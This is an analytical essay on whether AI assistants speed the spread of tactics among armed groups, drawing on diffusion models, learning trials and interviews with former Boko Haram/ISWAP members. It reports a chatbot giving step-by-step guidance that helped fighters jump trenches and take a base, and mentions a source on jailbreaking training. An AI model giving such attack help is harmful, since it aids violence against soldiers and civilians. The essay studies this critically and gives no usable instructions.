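Armed groups still prefer cheap and reliable tools, but this supports the sceptics less than they expected, because AI assistants turned out to be cheap and some users thought them reliable. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Such interviews are good evidence of what users believed but weaker evidence that they were right, because fighters killed by a wrong answer could not be interviewed. Belief still drives adoption, though, and leaders who think an assistant is accurate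 will keep paying for the subscription.

The warning about alarm also still holds, and Juelich partly agrees with it. She told the Washington Examiner that public debate concentrates on catastrophic scenarios, such as chemical and biological weapons, and overlooks the everyday help that armed groups get from AI. Some of her interviewees were open to using weapons that could cause mass casualties, but the factions' use of AI was conventional, and neither had managed to acquire such weapons.

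AI seems to offer armed groups efficiency more than new capability. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), Klein calls AI a "force multiplier" and argues that it is making existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism. CSIS expects AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning, but not to bring an overnight transformation. Nothing Juelich's interviewees described contradicts this, as they were using AI to get more advice on familiar activities.

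Efficiency matters for the spread of tactics, though, because a group that borrows a tactic is learning something that already exists, as the Tamil Tigers did with suicide bombing and ISWAP did with armed drones. A tool that helped a group learn an established tactic sooner would shorten the adoption lag and give defenders less time to prepare, even if it invented nothing. Whether AI assistants can do that depends on how much of the lag is spent on work they speed up.

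## Which delays an AI assistant could shorten

An AI assistant provides information and advice, so it might shorten some stages of borrowing a tactic but not others. The effect on the tactic's spread depends on how the delays within a group add up and how much one group's adoption prompts other groups to adopt it.

### How adoption builds up

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model of how households take up new products. He separated the influence of outside information, such as advertising, from imitation of people who already own the product. The same distinction works, roughly, for armed groups. In the Bass diffusion model, the number of new adopters per year is

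dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N).

N is the number of groups that have adopted the tactic so far and M is the number that ever will, so M − N groups have yet to adopt it. The first bracket is roughly the chance that any one of these remaining groups adopts in a given year. The effect of outside information, p, stays constant, while the effect of imitation, qN/M, grows as the tactic spreads. The number of new adopters per year rises at first because there are more groups to imitate, peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, and then falls because few groups are left to adopt.

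In this invented example, 100 groups eventually adopt a tactic. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.3 a year, each group has about a 1 per cent chance of adopting in the first year. Once half have adopted, each remaining group has about a 16 per cent chance a year. The table shows what happens if p triples, or if q rises by half instead.

| Invented case | Ten groups have adopted | Adoption peaks | Ninety groups have adopted |
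|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, q = 0.3 | 4.8 years | 11 years | 18.2 years |
| p = 0.03, q = 0.3 | 2.4 years | 7 years | 14 years |
| p = 0.01, q = 0.45 | 3.9 years | 8.3 years | 13.1 years |

Better outside information matters most at the start, when there are few examples to follow. Stronger imitation matters more later, and by the time ninety groups have adopted the innovation, the case with stronger imitation has overtaken the case with better information.

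An AI assistant would most obviously raise p, because it can explain a tactic to a group that has never met anyone who used it. It might also raise q by helping a group understand a tactic it has seen another group use. But the history of suicide bombing suggests that better information would raise p only for groups that wanted a tactic and lacked the knowledge to use it.

M may not change. It depends on how many groups have a use for the tactic, an organisation that can absorb it and supporters who will tolerate it. An assistant could raise M only if a lack of skill kept some groups out. The terrorism researcher Rueben Dass, quoted in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), expects many more attacks that involve AI in some way, but doubts that there will be many more attacks because of it. He was talking about attacks, but the same distinction applies to the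 number of groups that adopt a tactic.

We can't tell from early figures which parameter has moved. When nobody has adopted yet, the model gives pM new adopters a year, so tripling p has almost the same early effect as tripling M. In the example, either change produces about three and a half adopters in the first year instead of one. The number of armed groups with at least one drone attack rose from six to 91 in five years, and a curve fitted to those two points could reflect either the same groups starting sooner or many more groups eventually starting.

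The model also oversimplifies how tactics spread between armed groups. It gives every adopter the same influence on every group that has not adopted, whereas Horowitz found that two groups, Hezbollah and al Qaeda, had most of the influence. It leaves out countermeasures and assumes that no group gives up a tactic. It is useful for seeing which changes would matter and when, but not for forecasting a date.

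### Adding up the stages

The model doesn't break down the time a single group takes to adopt a tactic. Suppose a group takes 6 months to hear of a tactic, 6 to decide on it, 4 to get the materials and people, 12 to learn it and 8 to make it routine, for a total of 36 months. If AI halves the learning stage and changes nothing else, the total falls by 17 per cent, to 30 months. These numbers, like those in the table, are illustrative.

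Even an assistant that made learning instantaneous would leave 24 months of the 36-month lag. Halving the lag would mean removing 18 months, which is more than the entire learning stage. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part took.

Savings accumulate when groups learn from each other in sequence. If four groups adopt an innovation one after another, each starting only when the previous one has finished, the fourth finishes after 144 months without AI and 120 with it. Defenders facing the fourth group have two years less to prepare, although the time saved is still 17 per cent of the total.

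Stages can overlap, and a group that is still looking for recruits while it learns gains little from learning faster. But a hard learning stage also makes some groups give up. If half the groups that start learning a tactic abandon it, and an assistant cuts that to a third, the number of adopters rises by a third even if no group finishes sooner. That would change M, and it could matter more than the months saved.

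It is also a large assumption that an assistant could halve the learning stage for a complex tactic, which people learn more through practice than reading. The calculation therefore depends on whether an assistant can do the work of a trainer.

### Teaching at a distance

The Islamic State's virtual planners are the nearest historical comparison for an AI assistant, because they gave recruits experienced advice without meeting them in person. According to *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018), the group's leaders turned to them after military, intelligence and police work, together with tighter border security in Turkey, made it harder to send trained fighters home to attack the West. The planners used messaging apps to gather recruits abroad, advise them and choose targets. HSToday defines a virtually planned plot as one in which the attacker receives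 sustained online guidance but has no physical connection to the group, such as having trained or fought with it.

Opinions of remote planning differed sharply. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) counted 14 American cases involving 19 people and called the method a "game changer". *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024) examined 57 plots that the Islamic State directed remotely between 2014 and 2020 and found that 89 per cent had failed. About six succeeded, mostly with simple methods such as knives and vehicles. The 2018 article likewise found that remotely planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than those by returning fighters, though it suggested that attacks in South-East Asia might be a warning of worse to come.

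Dass suggests two reasons for the failures: security services could intercept the messages, and no experienced person was present. Only the second concerns teaching. In five of the seven American cases that involved an attack plot, an FBI informant or undercover agent was also in touch with the plotter, and a plot that ends in a sting is weak evidence of how good the advice was. Many of the plotters were also isolated or careless people whom a camp might have turned away, so they might have done badly even with a trainer present. The successes were mostly simple, which is better evidence because it matches what Knoll found for bombs in Iraq.

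The planners also relied on older ties more than the word "virtual" implies. War on the Rocks reports that the Islamic State assigned them to regions by nationality and language, which let them reach existing contacts. Neil Prakash, its Australian planner, and the members of a Melbourne cell that police broke up in April 2015 all had links to the same Islamic centre. Dass makes a similar point about the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, which killed more than 130 people. The attackers allegedly received guidance through Telegram, but investigators believed they also belonged to a wider network in Dagestan. Dass thinks such networks probably contributed a great deal.

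Dass said in the 2026 article that lone attackers now turn to chatbots for some of the support that virtual planners used to give, but he would not say that AI had replaced human planners. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, is more worried. He accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information, but thinks a coach who answers questions is different from a manual.

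Unlike a virtual planner, an assistant can serve any number of users and cannot be killed or arrested. Remotely directed plots fell steeply after 2016, partly because airstrikes and arrests had removed the main planners. But an assistant does not provide the orders, encouragement and membership of a cause that planners offered, which may have mattered more than advice to some recruits. Chatbot conversations are also not necessarily hidden from investigators, since court filings increasingly include suspects' chat logs. Like a planner, an assistant knows only what the user chooses to tell or show it.

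### Novices with and without AI

Randomised trials are a cleaner test because chance decides who gets the AI. Existing trials come from civilian teaching and research, and their participants are mostly students working in safe, well-equipped rooms.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of novices doing complex biological work in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on unfamiliar practical work with no human teacher. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI assistants of the time. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

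That is no sign of a benefit, but the trial could easily have missed one. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a much larger benefit, predicting that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish.

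On one of the easier tasks, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average, and 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. On this evidence, the assistants helped people start and make progress, but not finish the hardest work.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single assistant. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do a task may convey what text can't. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the assistants more did no better on the task the researchers checked. The study used mid-2025 models, and later ones are considerably stronger, so the effect may well be larger now.

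The trial saved six days in eight weeks, or about a tenth. If that were typical, cutting a tenth from a 12-month learning stage would bring the 36 months down to just under 35, and the earlier stage calculation would seem to overestimate the time saved.

AI assistance seems to help more clearly when learners already know more of what a task demands. In *Exploring the Application Capability of ChatGPT as an Instructor in Skills Education*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave 187 dental students in China a week to learn a procedure, either from videos alone or from videos and ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group averaged 73.1 on a practical test, and the others averaged 65.5. Nearly all of the gain went to students with weaker spatial ability, who scored 70.2 with ChatGPT and 55.4 without. The model was already old, so a stronger one might have helped more. But the students were in their fourth or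 fifth year and knew the theory, the test was on a simulator, and there was no group with a human teacher.

Evidence of this kind is scarce. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (2026), a review of randomised trials, found only seven that measured practical skills. Only one of those, with 187 participants, used a large language model. The other six tested other kinds of AI, and their combined results showed no clear difference.

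Trials in surgical training have directly compared human teachers with AI. The AI is a program that tracks a trainee's instruments in a simulator and alerts them to errors, rather than a chatbot. Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, combined three such trials with 281 students and found no significant difference in technical skill. They warn against reading this as equivalence, because the trials' results differed. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (2026), another review, found a small advantage for AI when experts rated the students' work, but with low certainty.

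In a 2022 trial by Fazlollahi and colleagues, students with an AI tutor scored far better than students taught remotely by human experts. In the trial by Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, the human teachers stood beside their students, who did better than those with the AI tutor. This is what one would expect if much of a trainer's value lies in being there, but the two trials used different AI tutors, so distance may not be the reason.

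Giglio and colleagues divided 87 medical students into three groups for a simulated brain operation. The first group heard the AI tutor, the second had a human instructor who repeated the AI's exact words, and the third had an instructor who saw the AI's error alerts but gave advice in his own way. On a scale from −1 for a novice to 1 for an expert, the third group scored 0.26 higher than the AI-only group in the fifth practice round and 0.20 higher on a more realistic operation. The second group also scored 0.23 higher than the AI-only group in the fifth round. The same AI that taught the first group did the scoring, so any bias in the scoring should have favored that group.

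The advantage disappeared in the sixth and last practice round, when nobody received feedback. The whole session lasted 90 minutes. A single instructor taught the group that did best, so his talent may explain part of its success. The result is still good evidence that a human teacher can use what an AI detects.

A surgical simulator is also close to ideal for AI coaching, because it measures the trainee's hands five times a second and has a fixed standard of expert performance. An assistant on a phone has neither the measurements nor the standard, so its coaching is more like that of the chatbots in the trial by Hong and colleagues than that of the surgical tutor.

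### Trainers who bring the AI with them

Boko Haram's factions learned to use AI from foreign trainers, which fits the surgical result better than the idea of an assistant as a substitute teacher. Juelich told AFP, in the report eNCA published, that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought". This fast adoption came with personal ties, so AI may add to those ties without replacing them.

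However, a group may need a visitor only once, to introduce it to AI, and could then ask the assistant questions it would otherwise have saved for the next trainer. Its initial dependence on outsiders would then fade. The interviews don't settle whether this happens, because the Islamic State kept up its support for several years.

Who gains would depend on whether AI mainly adds to personal ties or can replace a trainer. In the first case, groups that already have experienced allies would benefit most and draw further ahead of isolated ones, which in the Bass model is mostly a rise in q. In the second, isolated groups would have the most to gain, and the change would be closer to a rise in p, with new adopters appearing early and in places with no known link to earlier users. The trials so far give more support to the first possibility for complex skills, while for simple skills a group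 may never have needed a trainer.

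## Fitting a borrowed tactic to local conditions

A group that borrows a tactic usually has to change it before it works. The first users developed it for a particular enemy and terrain, with the supplies they could get, and within the limits of what their recruits and supporters would accept. A borrower rarely shares all of those conditions.

The Tamil Tigers kept the core of suicide bombing but used it mostly for assassinations and against guarded targets. The Provisional IRA put its volunteers' safety first and forced outsiders to drive some of its bombs. This looks like suicide bombing without the part the group's members wouldn't accept. Drone operators in Myanmar had to change their methods because the army learned to jam their drones, and bomb-makers who moved from Iraq to Afghanistan had to work with somewhat different materials.

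### Trial, error and old hands

Armed groups have mostly adapted borrowed tactics by trial and error. If each version they try independently has a probability s of working, they will need 1/s tries on average to find one that works. If s is 0.1, that means an average of ten tries, and a failed try in war can get people killed.

An experienced specialist reduces the number of tries a group needs by ruling out versions that are bound to fail. If this doubles each try's odds of success from one in ten to one in five, the average falls from ten tries to five. Losing such a person can therefore set a group back even if every member has read the same manual.

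ISWAP has had both specialists and room to experiment. HumAngle's *ISWAP Used Theology to Absorb the Shock of Its Deadliest Week* credits its survival to a pool of experienced first-generation figures who could replace commanders who died, though that generation is shrinking. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, finds that the group's fragmented territory gives zone commanders more freedom over operations. They can therefore try a tactic locally without first persuading the whole organisation.

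An assistant's advantage over a manual should be greatest at this stage, because the user can describe the particular case that is causing difficulty. The assistant might raise s, as a specialist does. Two accounts that former ISWAP members gave Juelich suggest how this may have worked.

### The trench

The Nigerian army protects its bases in the north-east with deep trenches, which Whitehead (2026) calls a low-tech defence in *Islamic State Provided ISWAP With Satellite Links and Jailbreaking Training*. The trenches blocked ISWAP's fighters, who often attacked on motorcycles. According to Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, the group consulted AI tools after a trench stopped an assault on one base.

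A former member told Juelich that the group got the idea of jumping the trench from a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges, and used AI to learn how. In Ingram's *The Handler Was the App*, a former US counterterrorism official recounts that the group described its own equipment and the obstacle to the assistant, which replied with a series of steps. The riders then practised repeatedly. eNCA quotes the former member as saying, "The next time we attacked, we could jump." Ingram adds that they took the base.

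The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. If those figures cover everyone who tried, more than two-thirds of them died. The former fighter who told Juelich that trial and error can kill you was praising AI for its accuracy, but this group still lost fighters to trial and error.

Nobody can know whether ISWAP would have found the same solution without an AI assistant, because there is no similar group that faced the same trenches without one. The idea came from the film, the group already had the motorcycles, and the riders gained the skill through practice. People also jump motorcycles for sport, and advice on how to do it existed long before chatbots. ISWAP might well have tried the jump anyway, perhaps losing more or fewer fighters in training, or taking some months longer.

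Even if the riders could jump, jumping may not have won the battle, since a weak garrison or a larger attacking force could have mattered more. Former members may also be more likely to recount a consultation that ended in success than one that led nowhere.

### Smaller units

ISWAP also reportedly used AI to reconsider how many fighters to send. HSToday reports that one former fighter described an attack by 200 men in which 60 died. He said the group learned, with the help of AI, that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. What the group then did is less clear than in the trench account, because the fighter said only that it learned more about coordinating attacks and deploying smaller units.

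Former members credited this change with better-coordinated attacks and fewer casualties. But smaller units would suffer fewer casualties per attack even if the casualty rate stayed the same. Sixty deaths among 200 men is a rate of 30 per cent, and at that rate a unit of 20 would lose six. Judging whether the smaller units fought better would require comparing what each attack achieved with the number of men killed.

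The advice was not new, since guerrillas have long favoured small units. A commander who has just lost 60 men also has good reason to send fewer next time, whatever an assistant recommends. Other advisers may also have been available. In July 2026 the Nigerian military linked three foreigners to a failed ISWAP attack, and allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that one, a Palestinian known as Abu Ishaq, was believed to be the group's overall trainer. He or someone like him could have given the same advice if already there in 2024.

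Still, advice can make a difference even if the group has heard it before. A commander might accept criticism from an AI assistant that he would punish a subordinate for making, particularly if respected foreign allies had told him to trust the assistant. The assistant would then have helped the group more by helping it decide than by teaching it something new.

Attack figures don't settle whether AI helped. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, when they killed 384 people. A switch to smaller, more frequent attacks could explain the rise, but so could the drone trainers ISWAP had just received. Most of the AI use that Juelich's interviewees described dates from 2024, before the rise, which is compatible with a delayed effect of AI but is weak evidence for one.

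The two problems also differ in how quickly mistakes become apparent. A rider who follows bad advice about a jump finds out at once, but bad advice about the size of a unit could go unnoticed for months because battles depend on many other things. The group might even credit the assistant for successes it didn't contribute to.

### Wrong answers and missing knowledge

AI assistants sound just as confident when they are wrong, so users need to know the subject to catch the errors. Even organisations with many experts can miss them. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026), a study of Sudan's volunteer Emergency Response Rooms, cites a CNN report from September 2026 that the US military had a close call after using AI for a false intelligence report.

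Other errors occur because the assistant lacks local information. Kenney's mētis, the practical knowledge that varies from place to place, includes unwritten facts, such as which road floods in August or which village is on bad terms with its neighbours. An assistant can use such facts only if someone mentions them. Boko Haram's factions had specialists relay the fighters' questions, which made it less likely that these facts would reach the assistant.

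Language makes this harder, because models generally perform worse in languages with little text to learn from. Far less text exists in Kanuri and Hausa, two of the main languages of north-east Nigeria, than in English. A specialist unit can avoid much of the problem by asking in English, Nigeria's official language, but somebody then has to translate the fighter's account of what went wrong. A small group with no fluent speaker of a widely used language would have more trouble.

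Most people in Chad and Mozambique, which both have jihadist insurgencies, do not use the internet. That keeps many ordinary fighters from consulting an assistant themselves. It is a much smaller obstacle for an organisation, since a whole group can share one connection by passing questions on. Whitehead reports that the Islamic State supplied ISWAP with satellite links, and CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* mentions West African jihadists' use of Starlink, the satellite internet service. National rates of internet use are therefore a poor guide to access for a group with a generous ally, and a better one for a group that would have to arrange its own connection.

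### A test with Kenyan businesses

General advice may also help some users more than others. The best evidence comes from a civilian field experiment in Kenya, which Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They followed 640 small-business owners, whose problems differed from one business to the next, for five months. A random half could use WhatsApp to message an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other half received a standard business guide.

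On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start may have gained over 15 per cent, while those whose businesses were doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse. The effects on the two groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. In an earlier version of the paper, the estimated loss was about 8 per cent.

If a strong business earned 200 and a weak one 100, changes of that size would leave them with 230 and 90, so the strong one would earn about two and a half times as much as the weak one instead of twice as much.

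Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes this difference to the owners' judgement.

In the trial by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, the weaker dental students gained most from ChatGPT. This may be because the students were learning a procedure with an accepted right way to do it, whereas a business owner has to choose among many plausible suggestions. Fitting a tactic to local conditions is more like running a business in this respect.

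The analogy is limited because a failed attack is hard to overlook, while a shop that loses 10 per cent of its income may not find out why. The experiment also covered one country and used a model far weaker than current ones. Its separate results for strong and weak businesses are less certain than a result for the whole sample would be.

### Does AI replace adoption capacity or reward it?

A small calculation shows how the same advice can help one group and harm another. Suppose a share g of an assistant's suggestions are good and worth 10 points each to a group that follows them, while each bad one costs 20. A group that follows everything gains, per suggestion,

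10g − 20(1 − g).

With g at 0.6, that is a loss of 2 points. If a more experienced group follows 80 per cent of the good suggestions and only 20 per cent of the bad ones, it gains 4.8 points from the good ones and loses 1.6 from the bad, for a net gain of 3.2. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is the same as in Kenya.

The advantage of experience shrinks as the advice improves. With g at 0.9, the group that follows everything gains 7 points and the experienced group gains 6.8, because it rejects some good advice. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the Kenyan result may already overstate how much judgement matters for questions a model can answer from general knowledge. The result may hold up better where the answer depends on local facts, because a stronger model still relies on the user for those, unless it gets much better at asking for them.

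Boko Haram's factions resemble the stronger Kenyan businesses. According to CounterVortex, they staffed their AI teams with trusted people from senior operational and technical roles, including engineers and bomb-makers. Such people can recognise some bad advice before anyone acts on it. The factions also had commanders who could order a change and fighters who kept practising after others had died. An assistant supplies none of this, and a loosely organised group with the same subscription might have gained little more than a list of ideas.

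AI reduces the financial part of adoption capacity, since a subscription costs far less than a foreign expert. A group with capable people but no experienced allies could gain a good deal from it. But the evidence so far suggests that AI mostly helps groups that are already organisationally flexible. That judgement rests on one insurgency and one business experiment, and it could change if assistants become reliable enough for groups with poor judgement to follow them safely.

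## Whether tactics would become more uniform

Armed groups fight in different places against different enemies, so adapting borrowed tactics to local conditions should keep the groups different. But if many of them take advice from the same few AI assistants, they may end up with the same solutions. Uniformity between groups is easy to confuse with how varied each group's tactics are, but each group can use a wider range of tactics while the groups become more alike.

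### Variety within groups and similarity between them

A common index of variety is

1 − Σs²,

where s is the share of a group's attacks that use a given tactic, and the sum covers all its tactics. The index is the chance that two of the group's attacks, picked at random, used different tactics. A group with a single tactic scores 0.

Suppose one group carries out only ambushes and another only roadside bombings. Each then learns the other's tactic and uses the two equally. Variety within each group rises from 0 to 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and the groups now have the same mix of tactics. The table adds a third case, in which both groups keep only ambushes. Its figures are for groups that carry out equal numbers of attacks.

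| Invented case | Variety within each group | Overlap between the groups | Variety across all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group uses a different tactic | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Both groups use both tactics equally | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Both groups use only ambushes | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Suppose two armed groups carry out equal numbers of attacks, one using only ambushes and the other using only a different tactic. If each group then adopts the other's tactic and uses both equally, an army that fights only one of them has to deal with two tactics instead of one. A researcher who looked at all the attacks together would notice no change, because half would still be ambushes.

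In *Tactical Diversity in Militant Violence* (2017), Horowitz, Perkoski and Potter found in two separate databases that groups used more varied tactics where the state was more repressive and where they had more rivals. In *The Diversification of Militant Violence* (2016), a summary for general readers, Perkoski and Potter explain that some groups keep to a few tactics because a new one can distract them from what they already do well, and they can lose people in failed missions. Groups therefore take the risk mainly when they are under pressure.

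If AI made a new tactic easier to learn, groups might diversify under less pressure, and each would then use a wider range of tactics. The effect on uniformity would depend on which tactics they added. Groups that all took up the most common tactics they lacked would become more alike, as in the second row of the table.

Armed groups were already becoming more similar before AI assistants became available. Campedelli, Cruickshank and Carley (2021), in *Multi-Modal Networks Reveal Patterns of Operational Similarity of Terrorist Organizations*, compared 105 groups that had each carried out at least 50 attacks between 1997 and 2018. For each year, they sorted the active groups into clusters with similar tactics, targets and weapons. The number of clusters fell relative to the number of groups, and from 2009 on the same groups tended to stay clustered together. A rise in uniformity since 2022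 could therefore be part of an older trend.

The trend is less certain than it sounds. The ratio of clusters to groups can fall just because more groups are active, if the number of clusters doesn't grow proportionally. The database also sorts attacks into only nine broad types, one of which covers all bombings, so a suicide vest and a roadside bomb count as the same tactic. Groups could therefore have converged on bombing while using a wider variety of bombs.

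Similarity between groups depended on how active they were and how varied their attacks were. Ideology and region had no consistent role. One would not expect this if similarity came mostly from groups copying others like themselves. The earlier *A complex networks approach to find latent clusters of terrorist groups* (Campedelli, Cruickshank and Carley, 2019) also found that groups with opposite ideologies could behave very similarly, although jihadist groups stood out from the rest.

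### Does AI make people's work more alike?

The best-known early evidence comes from a study of short stories. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could get one starting idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Readers who did not know which stories had involved AI rated the five-idea group's stories 8.1 per cent more novel and 9 per cent more useful than those written alone. But the stories written with access to AI were also more like each other. Similarity rose by 10.7 per cent of the range found among unaided stories when writers could get one idea, and by 8.9 per cent when they could get up to five.

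Each writer did better with AI, but the stories as a group were less varied. An armed group might accept the same trade-off, since it cares about its own results and has no reason to preserve variety among armed groups. The comparison is limited, though, because the writers earned nothing extra for standing out and could only request starting ideas from the AI, not discuss them with it.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same question ranged from 71 to 82 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for randomly paired answers to different questions.

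That comparison makes the models seem more alike than they are, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, because any two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Even among answers that expressed clearly different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 80 per cent. Pairs in the original data scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers involved a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and rewording the request reliably produced more variety.

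Neither study compared the models with people, who also use river metaphors when they write about time, so neither shows that models are more uniform than people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison for creative tasks and found models' answers much more alike than people's. The size of such gaps depends on what researchers treat as normal, however, and according to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), estimates of excess agreement between models can almost disappear with a different baseline or a different set of models and questions.

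### Shared advice and shared mistakes

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for the broader problem of many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm and so making the same choices and the same mistakes. If every employer in a city uses the same program to screen job applications, an applicant it wrongly rejects will be turned down everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their argument that a shared rule can seem best to each decision-maker and still leave them collectively worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would.

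If armed groups all relied on one assistant instead of separate, equally reliable advisers, the average number of mistakes would stay the same, but the mistakes would happen together. For example, if ten groups have unrelated advisers who are each wrong one time in ten, one group is misled on average, and the chance that all ten are misled at once is one in ten billion. If all ten get the same answer from one assistant that is also wrong one time in ten, the average is still one group, but the chance that all ten are misled at once rises to one in ten.

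Armed groups that consult different assistants may still get similar advice, because AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

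Random picking is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because multiple-choice questions include plausible wrong answers, and people fall for the same ones. Shared errors may also become rarer as models become more accurate, even as the models become more alike. Still, two armed groups that use different assistants cannot count on getting independent advice.

Former members of Boko Haram described using six commercial assistants, so no single model supplied all their advice. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, also found Islamic State supporters experimenting with several chatbots, including some that run on a user's own computer. But researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, saw extremists sharing prompts and links to conversations on Telegram, DW reports. Sharing prompts could make the advice that groups receive more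 alike, as could trainers who taught several groups to use AI in the same way.

### Which choices people leave to the assistant

Similar suggestions lead to similar results only if people follow them. In experiments from *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people moved further from the AI's first suggestions the longer they worked with it. They recovered much, but not all, of the variety that those suggestions had suppressed.

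Competitive programming provides evidence about finished work. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 entries to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve the same data problem. The entries date from 2019 to mid-2026, before and after ChatGPT appeared. He measured the similarity of the code's wording and of the approaches separately.

After ChatGPT's release, the wording of contest entries became steadily more alike, but their approaches showed no significant change. The wording converged even among people who had entered contests before ChatGPT, so newcomers don't explain it. The clearest convergence was in the random seed, a number that programmers can choose freely to make random results repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent of the entries that set a seed used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel that was already popular among programmers.

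Burtch's explanation is that people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the assistant, which uses common defaults. If armed groups do the same, they would still choose their own tactics, but details they hadn't thought about, such as how long a training course lasts or how a unit writes up its failures, would become more alike. Burtch adds that people may also hand over the larger choice if they think the assistant knows better. An inexperienced group has more reason to do that than Boko Haram's factions, whose AI units included experienced bomb-makers and engineers.

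The analogy has limits. Kaggle contestants compete for places on a public leaderboard, which rewards finding an approach that others have missed. They also get quick feedback, whereas an armed group may wait months to learn whether a tactic works. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of AI and variety covered only a few fixed combinations of AI system, task and user, so the results may not carry over to very different settings.

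Work done entirely by AI does not have to be uniform. In Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues' *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two AI agents each made 20 separate attempts to answer whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already tackled with the same data. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams. Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex and used a wider range of methods than the human teams.

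Part of that result reflects variety within each attempt. Claude Code ran about 53 analyses per attempt, compared with about 16 for a sample of the human teams, but 20 attempts that each ran that many analyses could still closely resemble one another. On one outcome, a combined scale of support for social policy, both agents also departed from the human teams in the same direction, apparently because they tended to build the scale from a more uniform set of survey questions. So agents can share a habit even when their work looks varied overall.

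### Reasons for groups to stay different

Most tests of how similar AI answers are give every model the same question, but armed groups rarely ask identical ones. ISWAP wanted to cross the Nigerian army's trenches, which would not interest a group whose enemy relies on air power. Broekaert and Clarke expect more attackers inspired by the Islamic State to seek highly personalised advice from chatbots, and such advice should vary more than a manual that every reader shares. The argument is weaker when groups have the same problem. Two groups that fly the same model of consumer drone against the same jamming equipment would describe much the same situation and might well get much the same answer.

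Groups also use the same technology in different ways. JNIM uses drones for attacks, while al-Shabaab has mostly used them for surveillance. CSIS reports that Pakistan-based Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone in 2023 to drop one of its members into Punjab. An assistant could explain all three uses to any of these groups, but which one interests a group depends on its goals.

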